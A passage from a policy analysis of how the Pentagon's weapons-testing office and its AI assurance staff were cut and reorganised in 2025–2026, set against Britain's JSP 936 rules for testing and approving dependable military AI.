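| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
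| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The total for May is 37 short of 126. The table has no row for the directorate that handled emerging technologies, which may explain some of the difference. By January 2026 the office had regained about a quarter of the lost posts shown in the table. Cyber assessment had almost recovered, but land warfare had five of its 19 posts left.

Hegseth put the saving at more than $300 million a year, about 80 per cent of the $377 million that CBS News found in the office's 2025 budget. Staff cuts cannot account for most of that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* estimates that the office lost 100 to 200 contract staff. If each of 200 contractors cost $500,000 a year and each of the 96 abolished civilian posts cost $300,000, both generous guesses, the saving would be about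 $129 million. The rest would have to come from other spending, and the department does not appear to have published a breakdown.

### A shorter oversight list

The office keeps a list of the programmes whose operational or live-fire tests it oversees. According to GAO, the list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. It then shrank from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 35 per cent.

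Other published totals differ, partly because people counted on different dates and included different kinds of oversight. DOT&E also gives a total of 173 for 30 September 2025, which includes programmes it oversees only for live-fire tests. POGO reports that the number of programmes under oversight for operational testing fell from 251 to 152. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) gives 251 as the total for the whole list, and gives the number removed as 94 in one place and 99 in another. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* gives an earlier total of 272.

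Some programmes may have left the list before the order. POGO's figure of 251 comes from a list dated 8 May, nearly three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum. If that figure is comparable with GAO's 265, the list had already lost 14 programmes.

The later removals also had reasons other than staffing. Some programmes had finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others, according to Military Times. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. DOT&E says it also combined some entries to match how it was already overseeing them, which shortens the list without reducing the work. Nobody appears to have published how many programmes left the list for each reason.

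The office's staff shrank by more than its list of programmes did. In May 2025 the four warfare areas in GAO's table had 62 authorised posts for 251 programmes, or about four programmes per post. By January 2026 they had 28 posts. That is about six programmes per post if the list still held 173 programmes, and it would have been about nine if none had been removed. Workload probably rose by more than these figures show, because they leave out the contractors.

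### AI specialists and AI programmes

Before the cuts, the office had at least two senior people working on AI. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) lists Alexander as Chief Learning and Artificial Intelligence Officer. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) lists Nilo Thomas, the office's software and AI adviser, among the project's sponsors. The project drew on seven research organisations and supported the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

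The office closed that directorate in the reorganisation. It is not publicly known whether Alexander or Thomas still works there, or who has taken over the research on AI testing. The office has created a technical director post, whose duties might include that research.

The directorate also relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded non-profit research organisation. IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* describes work on methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, as well as training for testers. CBS News reported that in June 2025 IDA's president told his staff he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the directorate.

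IDA also stored the office's raw test data, and the office's staff lost access to it for about two months. Some of IDA's support has evidently resumed, because GAO wrote in June 2026 that IDA "provides" the office with analysis. It is unclear whether that includes work on AI.

Among its work for fiscal 2025, DOT&E lists a completed report to a Senate committee on testing the survivability of AI systems, though staff may have finished it before the cuts. The office says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics, and it plans to study where the department's test workforce now lacks expertise. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office could hardly make up for any shortage, since it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's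 ambitions*).

Losing reviewers could leave brittleness undetected, because reviewers look for conditions missing from a test plan. The office approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025. DOT&E reports that it often attached conditions to its approvals, and one common reason was that testers had not covered enough of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical settings. A reviewer who raised that objection to a test of Maven's vision models might have prompted a trial over jungle before the models failed in the Philippines.

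The remaining staff also told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That could affect tests of AI-enabled drones, which may work well until an enemy jams their signals, as happened to Anduril's early Ghost drones in Ukraine.

No public source appears to identify an AI-enabled programme that left the list. The removed programmes that Warren and POGO name include an Army assault aircraft, a new infantry rifle and several missile-warning systems. Some of these may contain AI, but neither Warren nor POGO says so. The office's 2026 report has no chapter on Maven, but Maven could still be on the list, because many listed programmes have no chapter.

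### Duplication, delay and the risk to troops

Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant, went beyond what the law requires, and slowed the delivery of weapons. A second review of the services' test plans takes time and may add little. In November 2025 he described the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The department would buy more equipment that might perform poorly so that troops could have new weapons sooner. This can be a sensible trade, because a drone crew that waits two years for a better detector has to search without it in the meantime.

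Some former officials partly agreed. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was useful but burdensome, and that "scaling it back might make some sense" because its scope had grown. An unnamed former senior defence official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* doubted that equipment would become less safe, because the services run the tests and have strong test organisations. The official said a change in testing standards would be more serious.

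The former official's reassurance was reasonable in May 2025, but it is weaker now. Standards have since begun to change, with the exemption for new software programmes and the planned overhaul of the test manuals. The services' capacity may also be changing. In an August 2026 letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth how he had accounted for cuts to the services' own test staff and facilities, though they gave no figures for those cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

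GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, which gives Hegseth's case some support. Nobody seems to have published how much time this saved, or how often the office had delayed a weapon before. GAO had also criticised the department's test policies in December 2025, partly because they did not involve testers early enough. Involving them earlier could make testing faster without any loss of independent review. According to Warren and Norcross, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

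Opponents of the cuts expected more serious harm. Warren argued that they would lead to deaths and might leave the office unable to meet its legal duties. POGO raised a similar legal concern and noted that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. The Stimson Center argued that faulty weapons would eventually waste far more money than the cuts saved. In her 2025 letter, Warren valued the new weapon systems removed from the list at $74.5 billion or more. One year's claimed saving is 0.4 per cent of that, so even a modest fault in a few programmes could cancel it out. The cuts would be responsible for that loss only if the services missed a fault the office would have caught, and nobody can say how often that happens.

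The most pessimistic forecasts have not come true so far. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, said its staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". Robert Behler, its director during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could produce the annual report. The office published the report in March 2026, about two months later in the year than the previous report. By then the office had 45 authorised civilian posts.

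The report was still critical. The office judged four of the 11 systems it could assess for effectiveness in fiscal 2025 to be effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. The fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order, so the report is little evidence of how the smaller office performs.

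GAO's audit is better evidence of the effects. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise. They also lost secure workspace for classified programmes. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services. The office replaced them with more junior staff who do two jobs at once.

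GAO reported the staff's warning that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". It did not identify any weapon that had done so, though an audit completed a year after the cuts was unlikely to find faults that nobody had documented. Staff have an interest in saying that their office is overstretched, but the lost posts and the two months without data do not depend on their opinion.

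Mark Cancian, a defence analyst who once worked with the office, took a middle position in t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, a German version of an MIT Technology Review article. He did not expect testing to become ineffective, but thought some problems might go unnoticed until combat. His view best fits the 2026 findings, which show that oversight has weakened but not whether troops have received worse equipment.

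Hegseth's motives are also in dispute. Anonymous sources told Military Times that the final provocation was O'Toole's plan to add Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project, to the oversight list. Officials feared delay and higher costs and took their concerns to the White House. The department has given only the reasons in Hegseth's memorandum and statements. The sources' account, even if true, would not show whether the office had been too large.

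### What Congress has done

Objections in Congress came mainly from Democrats, but Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, also questioned the cuts. He said they would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". The defence act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for contracts with research centres such as IDA. The same act reduced the director's control over tests of new software, which includes much of the AI that the department will buy.

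That protection may not be working. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft, says the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027. Congress had also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times.

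GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested questions for Congress. One is whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on the faster "middle tier" route for buying weapons. Some of the office's staff fear that the services will use that route to avoid operational tests. GAO also asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the department should store its test data itself instead of relying on IDA.

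In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the annual reports to the office's website. The department had said it removed the unclassified reports because adversaries could use AI to combine details from them into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Amy Henninger, the director who restricted access to them, had promised at her confirmation hearing to use the reports to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". Warren and Norcross also asked Hegseth 26 questions, including what part staffing had played in shortening the oversight list, and requested answers by 26 August. The department does not appear to have published a reply.

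## The Pentagon's AI assurance staff and their standing with leadership

CDAO's assurance staff are in a weaker position than the operational test office because the department can move them and change their duties by memorandum. Two reorganisations have affected them since 2022, and the second put another official between CDAO and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking leader.

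### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the under secretary

Jane Pinelis, who had led testing at Maven, joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in January 2020 as its first chief of test and evaluation. She announced in December 2021 that she was leaving the job. In early 2022 JAIC made her its first chief of AI assurance, but only part-time, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'*. She spent the rest of her time as chief AI engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

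Pinelis reported to JAIC's director, Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who reported to the Deputy Secretary. She was to oversee two other chiefs, one for test and evaluation and one for responsible AI, but JAIC had not yet hired either. Its first responsible-AI chief had left in October 2021. The permanent successor, Diane Staheli, did not arrive until May 2022, after JAIC had begun to merge into CDAO, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*.

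By June 2022 Pinelis led CDAO's AI Assurance Directorate, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022). Jon Elliott was the test chief and Staheli the responsible-AI chief. The head of CDAO also reported to the Deputy Secretary, so the merger added no layer of management. But CDAO had absorbed the department's chief data officer and its Defense Digital Service, so assurance probably had to compete more for its leader's attention.

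In August 2025 the department placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

| Period | Officials between the assurance chief and the Deputy Secretary |
|---|---|
| JAIC, early 2022 | JAIC's director |
| CDAO, from June 2022 | The head of CDAO |
| CDAO, since August 2025 | The head of CDAO and the under secretary |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that the assurance chief reports directly to the head of CDAO. CDAO does not appear to have published a current organisation chart that would confirm this.

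The extra layer between CDAO and the Deputy Secretary matters most in a dispute. Suppose CDAO's testers find that a detector fails over snow, but the Army wants to field it anyway. Before August 2025, the head of CDAO could take the matter straight to the Deputy Secretary. Now it goes first to the under secretary, who may decide not to pass it on.

The move could also help the testers. The under secretary can already delay the largest programmes by rejecting their test strategies. An under secretary who cared about brittleness could do this when the assurance staff advised it. But the under secretary is also responsible for developing new technology, and may not want to slow it down.

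Direct access to the Deputy Secretary had not solved CDAO's problems either. In November 2024, nine months before the move, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2024) found that CDAO was working on AI strategy and policy but needed to do more to ensure effective governance. The inspectors thought this important enough to drop their planned review of how CDAO buys AI and focus on policy.

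### Why assurance loses contests for priority

Air Force leaders asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how their service tests AI. The resulting report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the service had not given AI testing the priority it had long given other testing. Testers mostly relied on procedures they had made up for each project. The findings are three years old and cover only the Air Force and Space Force, but they are the most detailed public account of the problem.

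Assurance costs money immediately, and its benefits are hard to see. Suppose a $2 million test lowers the chance of a $50 million failure from 10 to 4 per cent. It prevents $3 million in losses on average, so it is worth buying. If 100 programmes each buy such a test, about six will avoid a failure, about four will fail despite the test, and about 90 would not have failed anyway. Even in the six, leaders see only that a fault was repaired and what it cost, and nobody can prove that the $50 million loss would have happened.

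The National Academies committee expected Air Force leaders to substantially underestimate what modern test facilities and data management would cost. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who led Maven and then became JAIC's first director, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that if officials believe they will lose to China unless they field AI as fast as possible, they will discover on the battlefield that systems don't work as intended.

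In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, Pinelis said that soldiers, acquisition officials and allies each need their own reasons to trust a system. A soldier might ask when a detector fails, an acquisition official whether it meets the contract, and an ally whether it can be trusted in a joint operation. Her staff would need evidence for all three groups, while a vendor can impress generals with one good demonstration.

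Elliott said at a Pentagon conference in June 2022 that the department had always been short of test experts and that AI experts were in demand everywhere, so people who were both were very hard to find. Harper's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* also reports Elliott's example of a lorry that testers drive 5,000 miles around a track. The test works for an ordinary lorry because the miles wear out its weak parts, but a self-driving lorry might complete all 5,000 miles and then fail on the first road that looks different from the track.

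Elliott proposed teaching AI specialists how the military tests, and military testers how neural networks work. The National Academies committee doubted that the Air Force could train people fast enough to meet demand over the next five years. Several speakers told the committee that the service did not know how many of its people had AI skills. The committee recommended a survey, followed by codes in personnel records so that the service would not post scarce AI testers to unrelated jobs. The Air Force Test Pilot School has since run its first course on testing AI, in partnership with Stanford University.

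The whole department has the same difficulty counting its experts. In August 2024 it told GAO that it would label the jobs in its AI workforce by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Until it labels those jobs, it will struggle to tell how many AI testers it has or needs.

Testers also depend on programmes that control money and schedules. The test range at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida charges its users, an arrangement the National Academies report calls "pay to play". A test team with an urgent question about an AI model may have to wait for funding. If a programme manager has to deliver a drone by June, two extra weeks of test flights over snow take money and time from the programme, while the benefit goes to the unit that later flies the drone in winter.

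The committee heard of one programme owner who put overly restrictive conditions on updates to an AI component. In another case, delayed flight tests held up rapid testing of an aircraft's AI capability. The committee still wanted the Air Force to build AI into its established programmes where practical, with AI testing in each programme's main test plan. That would give testers a place in the budget, but aircraft delays could hold up their work. The committee therefore advised testers to do much of that work before engineers install the model.

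Much of the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI is not binding. Its general test instruction did not cover AI when the committee examined it, so it gave AI testers only "guiding principles". The 2024 manual has since set binding procedures for operational tests of some kinds of AI. But CDAO's frameworks remain advice, and its responsible-AI policy rests on a memorandum. A manager who ignores CDAO's advice may face no consequence unless a more senior official objects.

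### The case for a senior test official

The National Academies committee's main proposal was that a general or senior civilian should lead AI testing across the Air Force and Space Force. It found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had enough authority to make the necessary changes. The commander of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin was already chief of AI test and operations, but could not change how the rest of the service worked.

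The new official would report to the Secretary and have money, staff and the power to act on the Secretary's behalf. The committee did not want the Air Force's chief data and AI officer to add this job to their existing one, because the work requires specialist knowledge of testing. The committee also wanted the official to direct independent red teams.

The committee cites a precedent from the Air Force. After an earlier National Academies study recommended putting one person in charge of experimentation, the chief of staff gave the job to Gen. Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a planning and experimentation group that reported to her. The committee credits that group with stimulating innovation across the service, including work on the next generation of fighters.

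The precedent is encouraging but not a close match, because experiments can give leaders new aircraft to announce, while a test official will often give them reasons to delay. The office would need a Secretary who still supported it after the first unwelcome result. It is unclear whether the Air Force ever created the post. The reorganisation of CDAO shows how easily a later leader could move the office down the hierarchy.

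### The audit of October 2026

GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 is the most recent outside review of part of the assurance function. It examines the department's responsible-AI policy and reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. A 2023 memorandum authorised the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny.

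These figures do not cover CDAO's test staff. In 2022 the test chief and the responsible-AI chief had separate staffs under Pinelis, as her CSIS biography also indicates. The boundary is less clear now, because CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task included "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". CDAO does not appear to have published how many testers it employs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test staff is equally short of people.

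CDAO officials told GAO they probably would not fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move under the under secretary, Military Times reports. The division mainly produces guidance and tools for others to use, and even ten people could not supervise every project closely. If a review took one person two weeks, checking the department's 378 known AI uses would take three people nearly five years and ten people about a year and a half. CDAO officials think the true number of uses is higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

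The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI listed 64 efforts, such as building tools and setting up processes. By April 2026, it had finished about 55 per cent of them, with 29 incomplete. That share is a rough measure of progress because some efforts are much easier than others. One of the first efforts completed was having the department's organisations name or hire people to lead on responsible AI.

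A working council is supposed to help those organisations share methods and solve common problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI and a contribution to government-wide rules on managing AI risk. Officials from four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work on the 2022 plan and that Air Force officials struggled to learn how others had set up their oversight.

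The council stopped meeting while CDAO still reported directly to the Deputy Secretary and resumed in the month CDAO was moved lower in the hierarchy, so the move cannot explain the lapse. A staff shortage is a more likely cause, though low priority could explain both the shortage and the lapse. GAO warned that the council could lapse again because it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

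### What ten projects reported

GAO also surveyed ten organisations, including all five armed services under the department, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command. Between June and August 2025, each answered questions about one AI project. EconoTimes lists many of the answers.

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Had the organisation set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | 9 had |
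| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 had |
| Would someone continuously monitor the system's outputs in use? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to brittleness, because a team that does not monitor a model's outputs may not notice when new conditions make it less accurate. Three teams did not know whether anyone would monitor outputs, although the department's 2021 memorandum encourages it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have decided yet. But engineers who want to record a system's outputs should plan for it early, because storage and a data link are harder to add to a finished drone.

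The answers on risk are harder to interpret because GAO's summary does not distinguish teams that looked for faults and found none from teams that had not looked. The six teams that had identified risks may have tested more thoroughly than the four that had not.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

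GAO cautions that the results do not represent the whole department. Even if it had chosen the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent across all projects. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy, though GAO updated its project descriptions to March 2026.

The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing problem. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the audit.

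### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. It requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable models from leading AI companies, within 30 days of release. It also sets deadlines for a group of priority projects and requires the department to measure how new AI affects its missions.

Of the strategy's parts, the Barrier Removal Board could affect testers most directly. Kane and Chaudhry write that it can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements set by department policy, but not those set by statute. A waiver might remove a month of paperwork for an office tool, or a test on snowy images for a target-recognition model. The board's effect on safety depends on which kind of requirement it waives, and the department does not appear to have published a list of waivers.

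The strategy also changed the emphasis of responsible AI. According to GAO, it says that responsible AI means using models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic's attempt to enforce such limits on Claude led to a dispute with the department, which afterwards authorised more vendors for its classified networks. Removing a company's restrictions may let soldiers use a model for more tasks, but it does not make the model better at them. It can increase the need for tests, because soldiers may try tasks that the company never expected.

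Hegseth argued for moving faster in a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ. He called it unacceptable that the Pentagon worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He said military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He probably used "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users intend. On this view, an opponent will not wait for the Pentagon to finish testing, and a model that makes some mistakes can still be better than the one it replaces.

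Some people who want better testing accept part of this argument. Shanahan said that AI goes stale without regular updates, especially in war, and might then be worse than no AI. He thought updates could come within hours or days, too quickly to send each one to a central test facility, and suggested training people in combat units to test them. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worried about the department "getting bogged down in process" and said that a personnel system should face very different tests from a weapon. The National Academies committee also wanted a more flexible way to set requirements for AI and a test culture more tolerant of risk.

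Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the department has removed barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. For instance, it has added vendors without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because troops will stop using a model if nobody has worked out how it fails.

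The evidence for that last prediction is mixed. Troops in Somalia did disconnect Maven's first software because it was useless to them. Wallin also cited a DARPA programme for autonomous dogfighting, in which the software beat a human pilot in simulation, but its unusual manoeuvres in a real aircraft made the safety pilots switch it off. But some staff at Centcom seem to have trusted Maven to catch outdated records when it did not have that feature. Users who don't know a system's limits may trust it too little or too much, and too much trust is more dangerous when the system helps to choose targets.

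Thirty days is enough to run an existing benchmark, but probably not to design a new one or hold a proper trial with crews. The rule therefore increases the need for permanent test staff and tests prepared in advance. The Pentagon did not ask companies for Mystic Depot, its planned shared system for such tests, until two months after it issued the strategy.

Hegseth's comparison of risks also depends on testing. A leader can reasonably accept a model that misses 20 per cent of targets if the old one missed 40 per cent. But if nobody has measured the new model in the conditions where troops will use it, the leader doesn't know whether its faults are acceptable. A short test in only the most likely and most dangerous conditions may be enough to choose between the two models.

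The department has not yet shown that the strategy is producing results faster. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August. The delay is a reason to doubt that testing requirements were the main obstacle, since the board had the power to waive many of them, but it does not prove that too little testing was the cause.

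### What Congress and the White House have asked for

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security made assurance one of its four pillars and called for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not name an office to do the work or direct any funding to it. It also repeated the demand to deploy new models within a month. Assurance staff can cite the memorandum when they disagree with a programme manager, but the manager will still control the budget.

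A statutory duty would be stronger, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 appears to create one by directing CDAO to lead a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework would help testers compare models, but it would not by itself require anyone to test each new model before troops use it. The same act also exempts new software programmes from initial operational tests.

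Several senators want Congress to go further. On 21 September 2026, Democrats Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had made them more concerned that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance", Military Times reports. Reed has called for Congress to set clearer rules for military AI. Republican congressman Don Bacon also raised concerns about accountability at a hearing in May 2025, saying the department had plenty of senior officials but was often unclear about who was responsible for what.

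GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two earlier GAO recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the department would have to define which organisations handle particular kinds of AI collaboration, and put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce by a set date. Neither change would give testers the power to stop a brittle system, though the second could help the department count the people able to find one.

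## Britain's rules for dependable military AI

Britain has had a formal directive on military AI since November 2024, whereas the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy is based on a memorandum. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called Joint Service Publication 936, marks compulsory steps with "must" and good practice with "should".

The directive binds all ministry staff who research, buy, test or use AI. It also binds suppliers through their contracts, in which ministry teams must require proof of competence. It covers image recognition in surveillance systems, reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and language models in personnel work, but exempts low-risk uses of ordinary office software. It is broader than the American manual, which leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, though the directive gives no detailed method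 for testing either.

Teams may also depart from a "must" requirement that they cannot meet, if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished.

### Who approves the risk

Each use of AI gets an overall ethical risk rating, based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. Reliability is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, so a brittle model counts as an ethical risk.

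| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, such as the Army |

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose an Army team wants a small drone whose image classifier labels vehicles as military or civilian. A wrong label could lead to an attack on a family's car, so the team rates the risk as major. It then limits the drone to daylight flights over grassland and has an analyst check every label. With those safeguards, the rating falls to moderate, and the Army itself can approve the drone.

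If crews ignore the limit or the analyst approves every label without reading it, the true risk is still major, but the Army has approved it as moderate. The lower rating has also moved the decision to the organisation that wants the drone. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior leaders to review the risks with advice from qualified staff. AI used in attacks also gets "special attention", and the team must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.

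Every major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The official in charge of a medium- or high-risk project must tell this officer about it. When the buyers hand the drone over to the Army, the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

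By October 2025, 17 organisations had such officers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers are not "developers, testers, or certifiers", so the Army's officer would accept the drone's risk based on other people's tests.

### The evidence for a drone's image classifier

The directive requires evidence throughout a system's life. The right-hand column shows what the drone team might produce.

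| Stage | Compulsory evidence | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | An analysis of hazards and a description of the operating conditions | A list of dangerous errors, and limits on light, ground and height |
| Data | Separate training, test and verification sets, with a record of their origins | Images from different flights for each set |
| Verification | Results across the stated conditions and at their edges, and safe behaviour outside them | Scores at noon and near dusk, and proof that the drone gives no label at night |
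| Installation | An analysis of differences between the test equipment and the final system | The same images run on a server and on the drone |
| Use | Monitoring of performance and surroundings | A log of wrong labels and a check for snow |
| Update | Tests of both old and new abilities | New snow images and the old grassland ones |

The directive calls the stated conditions the operational design domain. A team could avoid testing its classifier on snow by leaving snow out of the domain. The team would then have to show that the drone still behaves safely if it encounters snow, for instance by withholding its labels. Li and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar images suggest this would be hard.

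For a civilian product, such as a farm drone that the Army buys, the team must also identify how military conditions differ and test for any drop in performance. This comes close to a compulsory test for brittleness. The rule on updates would also have covered something like Maven's overnight retraining in Ukraine.

The verification set serves the same purpose as the American independent test set, and a separate team uses it to check the model. The ministry only recommends collecting it separately from the training data, "where possible". A team could therefore comply with the compulsory rule on data by dividing one summer's flights into three sets, even though its verification images would closely resemble its training images.

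The directive sets no sample sizes or pass marks. It requires confidence in a system to be proportionate to the risk of failure, and each team must set its own numerical thresholds. Where AI replaces people, the team may be able to argue that it performs at least as well overall. Suppose analysts identify 80 per cent of vehicles on grassland and 70 per cent in snow, while the classifier identifies 85 and 30 per cent. If nine images in ten show grassland, the analysts score 79 per cent overall and the classifier 79.5. The classifier passes on this measure even though it misses most vehicles in snow. The team would see this only if it reported results for each condition separately, as the rule on testing across the whole domain implies it should.

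Teams must also involve users in testing, including after engineers retrain a model. The Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook for practitioners gives more practical advice. According to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, it includes templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance and limits. It also has "system cards" for the equipment around the model. A unit that borrowed the Army's drone could learn from its card that nobody had tested the classifier in snow.

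### What the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does

The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) runs trials, collects data and develops test methods. Its page *AI and data science* lists test, evaluation, verification and validation among the laboratory's areas of work.

Britain's best-publicised defence AI trial took place at Portland Harbour, on England's south coast. Over five days, about 200 scientists, military staff and foreign partners used ordinary cameras, infrared sensors and radar to record ships, ground vehicles and aircraft in simulated missions, according to BABL AI's *UK Conducts Largest-Ever Defence AI Trial Across Land, Sea, and Air*. ASDNews' *Largest Ever UK Defence AI Trial Conducted Across Land, Sea* (2025) reports that the United States and Australia took part. The trial reportedly produced data for training and checking models that recognise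 targets. Recording the same scene with three kinds of sensor should help testers identify the sensor whose loss would most harm a model's performance. But five days in one harbour can include only a little of the weather a ship meets in a year.

An earlier trial on Salisbury Plain had a similar purpose. *Dstl hosts pioneering trial to aid AI target recognition* reports that suppliers lacked suitable data. Dstl staff drove tanks and other armoured vehicles among harmless vehicles and buildings, partly so that developers could check how well their models recognised threats at different distances (Defence Online, 2022). The vehicles were in five areas of the range (Army Technology).

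The ministry planned to share these images with suppliers, so it would need others for independent tests. It could give suppliers the images from four areas and keep those from the fifth for testing. That would show whether a model had learned the background of the first four. But all five areas are on the same plain, so the test would reveal little about how well the model would work in jungle or snow.

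British testers have also used simulation to supplement field trials. In October 2023, they tested autonomous systems in a detailed simulation of Radnor Range in Wales, then checked the results at the range itself (Savage, 2023). For the drone, they could simulate thousands of flights and repeat 50 of them outdoors. If the classifier did much worse outdoors under matching conditions, they would know not to trust the simulator.

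None of these accounts gives a failure rate, and neither do the official announcements of a Dstl trial in which drones used AI to look for explosives. In *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*, the minister Luke Pollard speaks of "exciting results" without giving the number of explosives the drones missed, which a soldier would want to know. The ministry plans further trials to guide a purchase, according to *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*. Dstl may have recorded failures in classified or technical papers. But its public announcements contain no figure comparable to the 25 per cent that Simpson gave for the Air Force's missile program, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether British models are less brittle than American ones.

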